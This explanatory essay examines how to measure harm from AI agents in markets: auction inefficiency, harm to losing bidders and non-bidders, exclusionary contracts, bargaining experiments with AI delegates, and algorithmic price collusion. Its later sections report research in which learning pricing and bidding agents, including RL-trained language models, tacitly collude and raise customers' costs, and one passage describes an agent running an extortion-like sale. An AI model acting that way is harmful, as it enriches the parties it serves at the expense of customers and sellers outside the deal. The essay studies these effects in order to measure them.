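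Losses in the simulation were much smaller. It used more than 30,000 prompts, 110 existing models and approximate equilibrium bids. The auction lost 0.8 percent of the attainable value in a typical equilibrium and 1.2 percent in one chosen to be bad. With only four bidders, the loss depended on who was competing. An auction with one strong general model and three weaker specialists lost 5.1 percent in the bad equilibrium, while a similar one with two general models and two weak ones lost 0.8 percent. An agent's measured inefficiency can therefore change a lot when another bidder enters the market.

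The simulation, like case C, also shows that inefficiency and low prices are separate effects. In a group of four models with different strengths, winners bid 19.8 percent below their values on average, but the bad equilibrium lost only 1.2 percent of the attainable value. The seller wouldn't have received most of that 19.8 percent under VCG payments, though. The runner-up's value was on average 17.1 percent below the winner's, so VCG payments would also have been about that far below the winner's value. This comparison is rough because the two percentages are averages of slightly different kinds. Asker's stamp ring is a clearer case of lost revenue without much waste.

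An agent can also misallocate an item by declining to bid. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) examines a bidder that can pay for a better estimate of how well it would handle a query. When the platform set prices from cheap, inaccurate estimates of the competitors' abilities, the bidder turned down overpriced queries. Its surplus rose, and those queries went to less capable models.

None of these figures includes gains or losses to the user who wrote the prompt. Trivedi and colleagues assume that an answer is worth exactly what the user pays for it, so the user's net gain is zero. They also explicitly exclude externalities, such as a model's extra profit from placing an advertisement in its answer.

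### When losers care who wins

When bidders also compete outside the auction, a losing bidder's payoff often depends on who wins, contrary to the assumption so far. For example, a firm that loses a patent auction would usually rather lose to a company in another line of business than to its closest competitor.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models a sale in which a buyer can be harmed when another buyer gets the item. Each buyer $i$ has a value $\pi_i$ for owning the item, and the matrix entry $\alpha_{ij}$ is what buyer $j$ loses if buyer $i$ gets it. The loss can depend on both who wins and who bears it, and a buyer cannot avoid it by staying out of the auction.

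Suppose a government auctions one operating licence. The bidders are the agent's firm, another incumbent and an entrant that would take business from both.

| Winner | Worth to the winner | Agent's firm loses | Other incumbent loses | Entrant loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's firm | 6 | – | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Other incumbent | 5 | 0 | – | 0 | 5 |
| Entrant | 8 | 5 | 5 | – | −2 |
| Nobody | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

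The most the agent should bid depends on who would win otherwise. If it would be the other incumbent, the limit is 6, the value of the licence to the agent's firm. If it would be the entrant, the limit is 6 + 5 = 11, because winning also avoids a loss of 5. In general, a buyer $i$ who expects buyer $k$ to win otherwise will pay up to $\pi_i + \alpha_{ki}$. The entrant will bid no more than 8, so the agent can win at about 8. Its firm then pays 2 more than the licence's own value of 6 but is still 3 better off than if the entrant had won.

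Allocative inefficiency based on the bidders' own values is badly misleading in this example. It is zero if the entrant wins, because the entrant has the highest value, but that is the only sale that leaves the bidders and the seller collectively worse off than no sale. It is 25 percent if the agent's firm wins, although that outcome has the best total. This happens because, as Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005) explain in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, an item's worth to a bidder depends on who the bidder expects would win otherwise, so a bidder has no single value to compare.

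VCG payments still work if bidders report how much they would gain or lose from each possible winner. Without the agent's firm, the other two firms would do best if the other incumbent won, which is worth 5 to them in total. If the entrant won, their total would be only 3, the entrant's gain of 8 minus the incumbent's loss of 5. The agent's firm therefore pays 5 for the licence, the value to the incumbent it displaces. In an ordinary auction it also has to outbid the entrant, and pays about 8.

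Either incumbent can block the entrant, but each would rather the other paid for it. If the other incumbent wins at 8, the agent's firm keeps its business and spends nothing. Hu, Kagel and colleagues (2013) tested this with people in *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Auctions with Negative Externalities*. Two incumbents and an entrant bid for an item with private values between 0 and 100, and each incumbent lost 70 if the entrant won. In auctions with a rising price, an incumbent left bidding against only the entrant stayed in until about its own value plus 70, as the theory predicts, but dropped out at about its own value when only the other incumbent remained.

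While all three bidders were still active, incumbents often quit early and left the other incumbent to block the entrant. Hu and colleagues call this free riding substantial but far from complete, and say that a special rule for bidders who quit at a price of zero may have encouraged it. Entrants won more often with sealed bids, where incumbents could not watch each other drop out. In *An Experimental Study of Auctions with Externalities*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) also tested the opposite situation, in which one bidder's win helps the other two, and found coordination failures.

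A bidder can also benefit from a rival's win if it lowers the price she pays for a later item. *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (2011) gives an example in which two items, each worth 5 to a bidder, are sold one after the other. If she wins the first, she will have to pay 4 for the second, but if her rival wins the first, she will get the second for nothing. Winning the first item is therefore worth 5 + 1 = 6 to her and losing it is worth 5, so she will pay no more than 1 for it, and it may well go to a rival who values it less.

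The licence totals also leave out the customers. Suppose competition from the entrant would save them 12. The entrant's win is then the best outcome, at 12 − 2 = 10, and the agent's bid of 8, though it spares the bidders harm, keeps prices high for customers who had no part in the auction. Hu and colleagues note the same gap in their own measure of efficiency, which leaves out the benefits of entry for later competition.

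### Paying for no sale

If any firm's win in the licence example instead cost each of the other two firms 5, the total would be 6 − 10 = −4 if the agent's firm won, −5 if the other incumbent won and −2 if the entrant won. The best outcome would then be for nobody to get the licence.

The seller can make money from this. It invites all three firms to take part and announces that if one refuses, it will sell to whichever firm would hurt the refuser most. Each firm will then pay up to 5 to prevent a sale, so the seller collects 15 and keeps the licence. It could get at most 13 by selling, from the entrant, which values the licence at 8 and would pay another 5 to keep it from the others.

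Jehiel and colleagues prove that, when everyone knows the values and losses, the seller's highest possible revenue is

$$R = \sum_i \max_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ji} \; + \; \max\Big\{0,\; \max_i \Big(\pi_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\alpha_{ij}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The first sum adds up the largest loss that each buyer could suffer from another buyer's win. The remaining term is the net benefit of the best sale, or zero if every sale does more harm than good. In the original licence example, the total is 5 + 5 + 0 + 6 = 16. The agent's firm pays 11 for the licence, and the other incumbent pays 5 only to keep the entrant from getting it.

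The paper's real example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia didn't want the missiles themselves, but both feared that someone else would get them. Ukraine agreed to disarm, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. The case fits the model loosely, since Ukraine had good reason to give up the arsenal anyway. Keeping it in working order would have cost an estimated $5 billion a year.

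To the buyers, this looks much like extortion. When the seller collects 15 for not selling, the licence ends up where it does least damage, so nothing is wasted, but the three firms are 15 worse off than if nobody had ever offered the licence. An AI agent that ran this sale would score perfectly on a measure of waste. The scheme works only if the seller can commit to its threats, including threats it would not want to carry out. The firms would all gain by refusing together, but if the others refused, each firm would want to buy the licence cheaply.

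### Harm that bids don't reveal

A buyer's bid depends on its own value for the item and the harm it fears from others, but not on the harm it would cause. In a version of the model where each buyer privately knows both its value and the harm it would cause, Jehiel and colleagues find that the seller can take into account only the average harm that buyers with a given value would cause.

One example has two buyers, whose values and harms are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A revenue-maximising seller sets a minimum price of 0.75, compared with 0.5 if there were no harm, and collects at least 0.125 even from buyers who have no chance of winning. If the higher bidder has a value of 0.8 and would cause harm of 0.9, the sale goes ahead and total welfare falls by 0.1.

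People who don't bid are in an even worse position. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) defines a winning bidder's contribution as $v_i + e_i$, where $v_i$ is the item's value to the bidder and $e_i$ is the effect on everyone outside the auction, and notes that VCG auctions choose the winner by $v_i$ alone. Suppose an advertising slot is worth 10 to the seller of a fake medicine and 8 to a bookshop. The medicine advertisement would harm readers by 30, and the bookshop's would harm no one. The medicine seller wins and pays 8, which equals the bookshop's loss from being displaced. Allocative inefficiency among the bidders is zero, but the winner's total contribution is −20. The possible harm is unlimited because $e_i$ has no lower bound.

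In principle, the readers could bid to keep the advertisement away. Parker and colleagues object that this would favour people with money, and that readers can't judge whether an advertisement deserves their attention without first giving it their attention. They propose instead that the auctioneer audit bidders after the sale and charge a penalty that depends on the harm. If it audits only one bidder in ten, it charges ten times the penalty to keep the expected penalty the same. Advertisers who expect a large penalty stay out, and the others bid as before. Using simulations based on posts and user-written fact-checks from X, the researchers estimate that the benefit for political advertising on one large platform would be 1 to 10 million dollars a month, a range they call illustrative. The auditor would still have to measure the harm, which the bids don't include.

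The measures differ in which of the affected parties they cover:

| Measure | Losing bidder | Seller | People who do not bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocative inefficiency | Only if it valued the item more than the winner did | No, because the price cancels out | No |
| VCG payment minus the price paid | Yes, but only in a sum with the seller | Yes, but only in a sum with the losing bidder | No |
| Losing bidder's missed gain | Yes | No | No |
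| Revenue compared with competitive bids | No | Yes | No |
| Matrix of losses by winner and sufferer | Yes, for harm that follows from who won | Only with a column of its own | Only with a column of their own |
| Audited harm | No | No | Yes, as far as the auditor can estimate it |

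## Bargains that change the position of someone outside them

Some contracts benefit the people who sign them only because someone else loses. In 1987 the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton described such a contract between a seller and a buyer who expect a rival seller to appear. The example here adapts a simple version from the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, multiplying the amounts by 320 to avoid fractions and giving the buyer a share of the profit.

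A machine is worth 320 to the buyer, and the existing seller can make it for 160. Nobody yet knows the rival's cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 320. Without a contract, the rival enters only if its cost is below 160. It then charges just under 160, which the existing seller cannot profitably match. If the rival stays out, the buyer pays the existing seller 320. The rival enters half the time.

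Now suppose the buyer agrees in advance to pay the existing seller 230 for the machine, or a penalty of 150 if she buys elsewhere. The rival can sell to her only by charging 80 or less, because 80 plus the penalty is 230. So it enters only if its cost is below 80, which happens a quarter of the time.

| Average payoff | No contract | Contract | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 80 | 90 | +10 |
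| Existing seller | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Rival | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| Total | 200 | 190 | −10 |

Two thirds of the rival's loss is a transfer to the buyer and the existing seller. When the rival's cost is below 80, it still makes the sale, but for 80 less than before, and the other two share that 80. The remaining third is waste, because when the rival's cost is between 80 and 160, it stays away and the existing seller makes the machine at a higher cost.

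The signatories have no interest in keeping the rival out altogether. If their contract forces it to charge a price $q$, they save $160 - q$ whenever it enters, which happens with probability $q/320$. Their average gain is

$$G(q) = \frac{q}{320}\,(160 - q),$$

which is highest, at 20, when $q$ is 80. A lower price would take more from the rival each time but drive it away too often. None of this would show up in the breakdown rate, since the buyer and the existing seller always reach a deal, and their joint surplus rises from 160 to 180.

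The waste occurs only if the buyer and the existing seller enforce the penalty. Suppose the rival's cost is 120. The existing seller would make only 70 by delivering the machine, so he would rather accept 90 to release the buyer. If the rival then charged 135, the buyer would pay 225 in total instead of 230, and all three would be better off than under the original contract. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, show that renegotiation alone removes Aghion and Bolton's result. Inefficient exclusion returns when the model also includes investment in the relationship, for instance if the entrant has market power and the parties can observe the seller's costs but can't prove them in court. Even when renegotiation prevents the waste, the contract can still hurt the rival, which in this example makes 15 on the sale instead of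 the 40 it would have made without the contract.

A contract of this kind does not always discourage entry. *Contracts as a barrier to entry*, by Martimort, Pouyet and Tregouet, studies a buyer who privately knows how much she values the seller's service. The seller has a reason to favour entry because it helps him distinguish between kinds of buyer. If the entrant keeps part of the gains, the seller also has a reason to reduce entry, so the net effect can go either way.

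### When everyone signs

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, generalises the problem to one party who offers contracts to many others, each of whom is affected by what the rest agree to. Suppose the offers are public and the proposer pays each person just enough to accept. The proposer's profit is then

$$\pi = W(x) - \sum_i u_i(0, x_{-i}),$$

where $W(x)$ is the total surplus of everyone who negotiates, given the set of trades $x$, and $u_i(0, x_{-i})$ is what person $i$ would get by refusing while the others went ahead. The proposer can therefore gain by making refusal less attractive, even if the total falls.

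Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, give an example with 100 customers and a monopolist who asks them not to buy from anyone else. A rival would need at least 15 customers to operate efficiently, so 86 signatures are enough to keep it out. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects no rival, and loses nothing by signing. If competition would have saved each customer 10, all of them may sign for nothing and lose 1,000 between them. (A customer who expected nobody else to sign would want at least 10 for her signature.)

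Each customer is a party to one contract and a third party to the 99 others. If one customer tears up her contract, the other 99 remain, the rival still stays away and nobody's payoff changes. Each contract therefore has an externality cost of zero when measured separately, although together the contracts cost the customers 1,000.

The effect on those who refuse can also be positive. When a corporate raider who would run a firm better buys up its shares, shareholders who refuse to sell benefit from the higher share price. Each would rather keep their shares while the others sell, so the raider acquires too few. Segal proves that whenever the total surplus depends only on the total amount traded, there is too much trade if it harms those who refuse and too little if it helps them. If the proposer can make each person's deal depend on everyone's answers, she can achieve the highest total surplus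 while threatening anyone who refuses with the worst available outcome, as the seller of the operating licence did.

In Segal's model, "best" means best for the negotiators only. He notes that this standard has no normative appeal when contracts affect others, such as final consumers. A simplified version of one of his applications, in which a supplier sells to competing shops, illustrates this. Suppose two shops together can sell $X$ units at a price of $12 - X$ per unit, and the supplier has no costs. The supplier and the shops together earn the most, 36, if each shop stocks 3 units and sells them at 6 per unit.

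If the supplier negotiates with each shop in private, it can secretly sell one of them 4.5 units instead. The price then falls to 4.50. The favoured shop and the supplier can share revenue of 20.25 instead of 18. The other shop, which has already paid for its stock, takes in only 13.50 instead of 18. But customers gain a little over 10 from the lower price, so the total rises by nearly 8. The other shop and the customers are both third parties to the secret deal, which harms the shop and benefits the customers.

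### People dividing money with a silent third

Negotiators might hold back from such deals if they cared about the people affected. *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth and van Damme, 1993) tested this with 216 students at Tilburg University. In an ordinary ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. Güth and van Damme added a third player who receives a share but has no say.

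The proposer divided 120 points, worth 12 guilders, and had to give each player at least 5 points. Depending on the condition, the responder saw the whole proposal, only her own share, or only the silent player's share. Players changed partners every round. Half of the students played under all three conditions in turn, and the rejections in the table come from their games.

| What the responder saw | Responder's share | Silent player's share | Rejections out of 108 |
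|---|---|---|---|
| The whole proposal | About 40 | About 10 in later rounds | 1 |
| Only her own share | About 40 | Close to the minimum of 5 in the last rounds | 3 |
| Only the silent player's share | Less than the silent player's, on average | More than when the responder saw only her own share | 18 |

Proposers treated the other players well only to the extent that the responder could check. When the responder saw only her own share, proposers took more at the silent player's expense. When she saw only the silent player's share, she received very little herself. Güth and van Damme conclude that, in the second case, the responder used the silent player's share as a clue to her own. They also conclude that experienced responders never rejected a proposal purely for the silent player's sake.

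The proposers' behaviour is stronger evidence of indifference to the silent player than the responders' behaviour, because proposers could have given him more at any time. A rejection also took away the silent player's share, so a responder who cared about him had a reason to accept even a stingy proposal.

*Fairness in bargaining* (2005) varies how a refusal affects the outsider. In one version, a proposer and a responder divide 10 dollars, and if the responder refuses the offer, a third person gets 0, 5 or 10 dollars, depending on the game. When that payment is 5 or 10 dollars, a refusal costs the bargainers money and benefits the outsider.

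In Güth and van Damme's game, every accepted proposal divides exactly 120 points, so the welfare shortfall is zero whether the silent player gets 40 or 5. Whether he gains or loses depends on the baseline, since a share of 10 is a gain of 10 compared with no deal and a loss of 30 compared with an equal split.

### Deals that look good because someone is absent

Negotiation researchers call an agreement integrative when it creates value instead of just dividing it. In 1997 James Gillespie and Max Bazerman used "parasitic integration" to describe agreements that look mutually beneficial because they take value from an absent party. The contract with the 150 penalty fits this description because the buyer and the existing seller each gain 10 without giving anything up.

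*Dealmaking*, an advice article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes how Merck sold two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, and kept manufacturing them under contract. Ovation then raised the prices at least tenfold. Merck could have raised the prices itself, but the sale seems to have benefited both firms while sparing Merck the bad publicity.

Bazerman, Neeru Paharia, Karim Kassam and Joshua Greene ran an experiment based on this case. Participants were more forgiving of a price increase that followed a sale than of a much smaller one made directly by the original owner. Another group, who could compare the two, recognised the increase after the sale as ethically problematic. People who rate an AI agent's deals one at a time might make the same mistake, particularly if the harm comes later and through another firm.

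Bazerman advises negotiators to ask whether a deal creates a net increase in value for society, and generally to feel good about signing if it does. This test rules out the penalty contract, which lowers the total by 10. It allows the generator rental when the neighbour loses only 3, because the traders gain more than he loses and the test doesn't require anyone to compensate him.

### Three players trading chips

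In the ultimatum game, the proposer chooses the outsider's share directly. In markets, a deal usually affects outsiders less directly, by changing what they can buy and sell afterwards. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a game with this effect for *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*.

Three players trade chips in two, three or four colours, and each starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1. On each turn, one player offers some chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade. After nine turns, each player earns the increase in the value of their chips, or nothing if the value has fallen.

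Suppose a green chip is worth $0.50 to every player, while a blue chip is worth $0.90 to the agent, $0.20 to the second player and $0.80 to the third. The agent buys the second player's ten blue chips for ten green ones, gaining $4, and the second player gains $3. The third player holds the same chips as before but can no longer make the same purchase, which would have gained them $3. No value is wasted, since the blue chips have gone to the player who values them most.

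The trade may also help the third player, because the second player now has 20 green chips instead of 10 and can buy more of whatever the third player wants to sell. If players accept only profitable trades, the third player can also infer from this one that blue chips are worth less than 0.50 to the second player and more than 0.50 to the agent. Qian and colleagues programmed some artificial players, which they call Bayesian agents, to draw these inferences from other players' trades.

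The researchers score a group's total gain as a percentage of the largest total gain possible if all values were known and nobody ended up worse off than at the start. They had 216 people play the game and ran the same starting positions with Bayesian agents and with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the maximum and language models up to 62 percent. The Bayesian agents achieved between 74 and 80 percent, depending on the version. But every group had only one kind of player, so these results don't show how an AI agent affects a person who trades alongside it.

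### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, put people and AI in the same games. They recruited 324 people to play in groups of three and analysed the 81 groups, or 243 people, in which everyone finished. Each group played three games and had a different kind of AI help available in each, in random order:

- an adviser, which suggested a move that the player could accept or change;
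- a coach, which commented on a move that the player had drafted;
- a delegate, which made the move itself, with no possibility of a veto.

All three agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with prompts written for the game. Nobody trained the model on the game's payoffs, so the experiment is little evidence of what reinforcement learning on them would produce. In simulations, groups made up only of these agents achieved 59.5 percent of the maximum surplus, compared with 53.7 percent for the human groups in the earlier study.

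Everyone in a group had access to the same kind of help, but each player chose privately on each turn whether to use it. With the delegate available, groups gained 8.4 percentage points more of the maximum surplus than the earlier human groups ($p = 0.033$). Correcting for the three kinds of help tested raised the p-value to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The adviser and the coach made no clear difference.

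The comparison is also weaker because the groups without AI came from the earlier study, although the order in which groups used the three kinds of help was random. Adding 8.4 points to the earlier groups' 53.7 percent gives about 62 percent. That is higher than the 59.5 percent achieved by all-agent groups, even though players delegated fewer than half of their proposals. The gap is small enough to be chance, but a difference between the two sets of participants could also have contributed.

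### Where the 21.6 percent comes from

Zhu and colleagues report that delegates raised the surplus of "unassisted counterparts" by 21.6 percent, and their introduction describes the benefits to others as robust. The figure compares players who had access to the delegate but never used it to make a proposal with players in the earlier study. The former earned an average of 0.218 of their group's maximum surplus, and the latter earned 0.179. The $p$-value for this difference is 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after it.

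The players in the first average had chosen not to use the delegate. Those who used it in the same games earned less, averaging 0.201. Zhu and colleagues cite this difference as evidence that the delegates did not exploit anyone, but they acknowledge that stronger bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves.

Results from the other games support that doubt. Players accepted about as many AI-assisted proposals in games with the adviser (158) as in games with the delegate (160), and the average joint surplus for the two traders was also similar (3.20 and 3.29). If good AI-assisted proposals helped players who did not use AI, these non-users should have benefited about equally in both. But non-users in the adviser games earned 0.017 less than the earlier players, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that self-selection explains at least part of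 the apparent benefit of the delegate.

Even a reliable gain of 21.6 percent would not measure the effect on third parties. The non-users could trade with the delegates, so their earnings include profits they made as counterparties. They may also have used the delegate to answer other players' offers, since the definition covers only proposals. Some may have been in groups where nobody used the delegate, as would be the case for about one non-user in eight if players decided independently.

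Trades that people proposed without AI created an average joint surplus, the combined gain of the two traders, of 3.11 in the delegate games, compared with 2.68 in the adviser games and 2.75 in the coach games. People may have learned from the delegates' bolder offers. But joint surplus leaves out the third player and doesn't show how the two traders split the gain. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring inequality directly. They also warn that the benefits might disappear if people knew they were dealing with an AI.

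### Recording the outsider's payoff

In the chip game, a trade between two players never changes the value of the third player's chips at the time. Its effect on that player appears only in later turns. When software controls all three players, a researcher can replay the rest of the game many times from the same position, both with the trade and with the trade blocked. The cost to the third player $k$ is

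$$c_k = \mathbb{E}[u_k \mid \text{trade blocked}] - \mathbb{E}[u_k \mid \text{trade made}],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the replays and $u_k$ is the player's final payoff. In the example with the blue chips, $c_k$ is 3 if the third player would certainly have bought them and everything else stays the same. It is lower if the purchase might have fallen through, and negative if the second player's extra green chips bring the third player more than the missed purchase would have.

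People can't replay a game without remembering it, so the closest equivalent is to assign the delegate to one randomly chosen player, make its use compulsory and compare the other two players with those in groups that have no delegate. Zhu and colleagues call for an experiment with compulsory delegation. Since a player's surplus in this game is the sum of the gains from separate trades, researchers can also use the records to separate what each of the other two players earned from trading with the delegate from what they earned from trading with each other. Earnings from trades with the delegate are what they gained as counterparties. A change in their earnings from trading with each other, compared with groups that have no delegate, is closer to a third-party effect.

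The measure has to count gains as well as losses, partly because payoffs in such games depend heavily on luck. Suppose an agent has no effect on outsiders, but the random values of the chips leave an outsider 4 better off than the comparison group in half of the games and 4 worse off in the other half. The average loss is zero, which is correct. If the researcher counts every gain as zero, the agent appears to impose an average loss of 2 per game.

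## Costs to customers and auction sellers when agents stop competing on price

When two shops keep their prices high, their customers pay more, much as an auction seller earns less when bidders collude. The shops can do this without an agreement. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 2 per unit, and customers buy $10 - p$ units a day at price $p$. If both shops charge 4, each earns 6 a day. A shop that cuts its price to 3.90 attracts all the customers and earns 11.59 that day, a gain of 5.59. But if its rival responds by selling at cost for two days, the shop loses the 12 it would have earned on those days, so the cut isn't worth making.

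Two agents trained separately for profit can learn by trial and error to stop competing on price. If low profits tend to follow a price cut, each agent learns not to cut. High prices can also result from bad learning, for instance when an agent tries a lower price at an unlucky moment and never tries it again. Bidders in auctions can learn to keep their bids low in the same two ways, which reduces the seller's revenue. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the concern about such algorithms to around 2015.

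### The sellers' gain and the customers' loss

Researchers usually summarise the outcome with a profit-gain index,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the sellers' average profit, $\pi^N$ their profit under competition and $\pi^M$ their profit if they priced like a single monopolist. "Competition" here means the equilibrium of a single round. The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

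The formula does not include customers. They lose consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. In the example, competition brings the price down to 2. Customers then buy 8 units and gain an average of 4 on each, for a total surplus of 32. The table compares higher prices with that baseline.

| Price | Units sold | Sellers gain | Customers lose | Value destroyed | Index |
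|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 30 | 18 | 0.75 |

At a price of 4, customers pay 2 extra on each of the 6 units they still buy, and this overcharge of 12 goes to the sellers. Customers also lose a total of 2, which nobody gains, because they no longer buy two units that were worth slightly more to them than they cost to make.

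Raising the price from 4 to 6 increases the index by a third, but it increases the customers' loss by 71 percent and quadruples the waste. Above the monopoly price of 6, the index falls while the customers' loss keeps growing. The index is the same at prices of 4 and 8, but customers lose more than twice as much at 8. When the price is $m$ above cost, the sellers gain $m(8-m)$ and the customers lose $8m - m^2/2$. The waste is the difference, $m^2/2$.

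Some studies also report a price index, which puts the price on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. It is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the three higher prices in the table, so it at least rises whenever customers lose more. But neither index gives customers' loss in money, which depends on how much they would have bought at the lower price.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

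The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). It used Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries a random one. After each sale, it updates the estimate for the price it just charged.

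Two such sellers chose among 15 prices, and each could see both sellers' prices from the previous period. They knew nothing about demand and couldn't communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and ended each one when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. This typically took between 400,000 and several million periods.

The average index was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how fast the sellers learned and how much they experimented. With the settings the researchers examined most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

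Calvano and colleagues focus on prices and profits and do not turn them into a loss to customers, but their demand formula makes this possible. A unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price is 1.473, which is above cost because the two products differ slightly, and the monopoly price is 1.925. When both sellers charge $p$, consumer surplus per potential customer is

$$0.25\,\ln\!\left(1 + 2e^{(2-p)/0.25}\right).$$

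If both sellers charge about 1.77, the index is 0.85. Compared with competition, the sellers gain 0.19 and the customers lose 0.26 per potential customer per period. At the monopoly price, the sellers gain 0.23 and the customers lose 0.39.

Later work has found similar pricing in other algorithms but has not settled how common it is. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), sellers that used neural networks instead of tables also learned to charge more than the competitive price without being instructed to. But *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms use it widely. It also notes that Q-learning sellers that explore enough do not collude. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes the size of the threat from self-learning algorithms as still disputed.

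The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, whose margins rose by 9 to 28 percent after they adopted pricing algorithms, according to research cited in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023). *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that margins rose only in markets with more than one station. If the software had only helped stations judge demand, stations without a local competitor should have gained too, so weaker competition is a more likely explanation. The rise in margins shows roughly how much more drivers paid per litre, but not what they lost by driving less.

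### Bidders that learn to bid low

In an auction, the price the winner pays is the seller's revenue, so researchers can observe the seller's loss directly. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learning bidders compete a million times for an item worth 1 to each of them. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In theory, each should bid 0.95 in both a first-price auction and a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid.

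Average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price auctions but only 0.24 in the first-price auctions. First-price sellers therefore earned 0.71 less per auction and the bidders gained the same amount, giving a profit-gain index of about 0.79. The auctions destroyed no value, since the item was worth the same to both bidders. The pricing experiment had a similar index, but about a quarter of what customers lost there was gained by no one.

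Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations for the low bids. The best-supported one is that the winner of a first-price auction gains by lowering its bid to just above its rival's. When the two bidders' bids diverge and later become equal again, they therefore tend to be lower than before. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid does not affect what it pays, so the winner gains nothing by lowering it.

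Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won removed most of the seller's loss. Originally, bidders learned only whether they had won, so each could update its estimate only for the bid it had made. The added information let them calculate what every other bid would have earned, and bids rose close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format.

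The size of the effect depends on the algorithm's settings and on the number of bidders. The bidders started with unrealistically high estimates for every bid so that they would try them all. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depended on such settings. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added a third bidder, revenue in first-price auctions rose, but tacit collusion persisted.

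### Collusion or poor learning?

Calvano and colleagues say that high prices alone do not prove collusion. To economists, collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it unprofitable for any seller to undercut the others. Sellers might instead charge high prices because they have not learned that a lower price would earn them more. In a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, learning firms restricted their output even more when they had no memory and no regard for the future, and so could not punish anyone. If high prices are a mistake, firms might soon replace the software that sets them.

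Researchers have used several tests to tell the two apart:

- **Force a price cut.** After training, Calvano and colleagues made one seller cut its price for a single period. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the other responded with a cut of about 13 percent. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods, and more than 95 percent of the forced cuts reduced the cheating seller's total profit.
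- **Remove the means to collude.** When the sellers cared little about the future, the index fell to 0.16. About 0.12 of that could result from rounding the competitive price up to the next available one. Sellers without memory also made only modest gains.
- **Look for missed profit.** In about half the sessions, neither seller could have done better against the other's strategy. On average, sellers gave up only 0.2 percent of the profit available to them.
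- **Change how the agents learn.** *Learning to Charge More* cites a 2022 study in which sellers set prices close to the monopoly level when they learned only from prices they had charged. They priced competitively when they also calculated what other prices would have earned.

The first three tests support collusion as the explanation for high prices in the pricing experiment. But the last one suggests that those prices also depend on a limitation in how the algorithms learn, as the low bids did in the auctions. The auction bidders had no memory of past bids, so they could not follow a punishment strategy, yet they cost the seller 0.71 per auction. Their low bids persisted over 100 million auctions in which they never stopped experimenting, so stopping too early was not the only cause.

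In 2024, Epivent and Lambin showed that Q-learning sellers also start price wars when a rival is forced to raise its price, even though the rise sends them extra customers. This is another reason for caution about treating price wars as punishment for cheating, because the sellers respond to any departure from the usual prices.

A punishment test can also miss high prices that don't depend on a threat of punishment. *Learning to Charge More* describes sellers whose prices stay fixed at a high level once they stop experimenting. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) discusses spontaneous coupling, in which two algorithms' learning becomes statistically linked. At a given price, customers lose the same amount whichever mechanism produced it.

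### Language models trained in a market

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, applied the forced-cut test to language models trained by reinforcement learning. They used the same demand and costs as Calvano and colleagues. In each period, a model read a plain-language description of the market and the prices, sales and profits of the last eight periods, then replied with a price. They prompted it to maximise total profit and did not mention collusion or punishment.

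Most of the pricing experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba. It played sessions of 16 periods, and the training method favoured prices that led to more profit than average, counting later profits at a discount. It trained with one of three partners:

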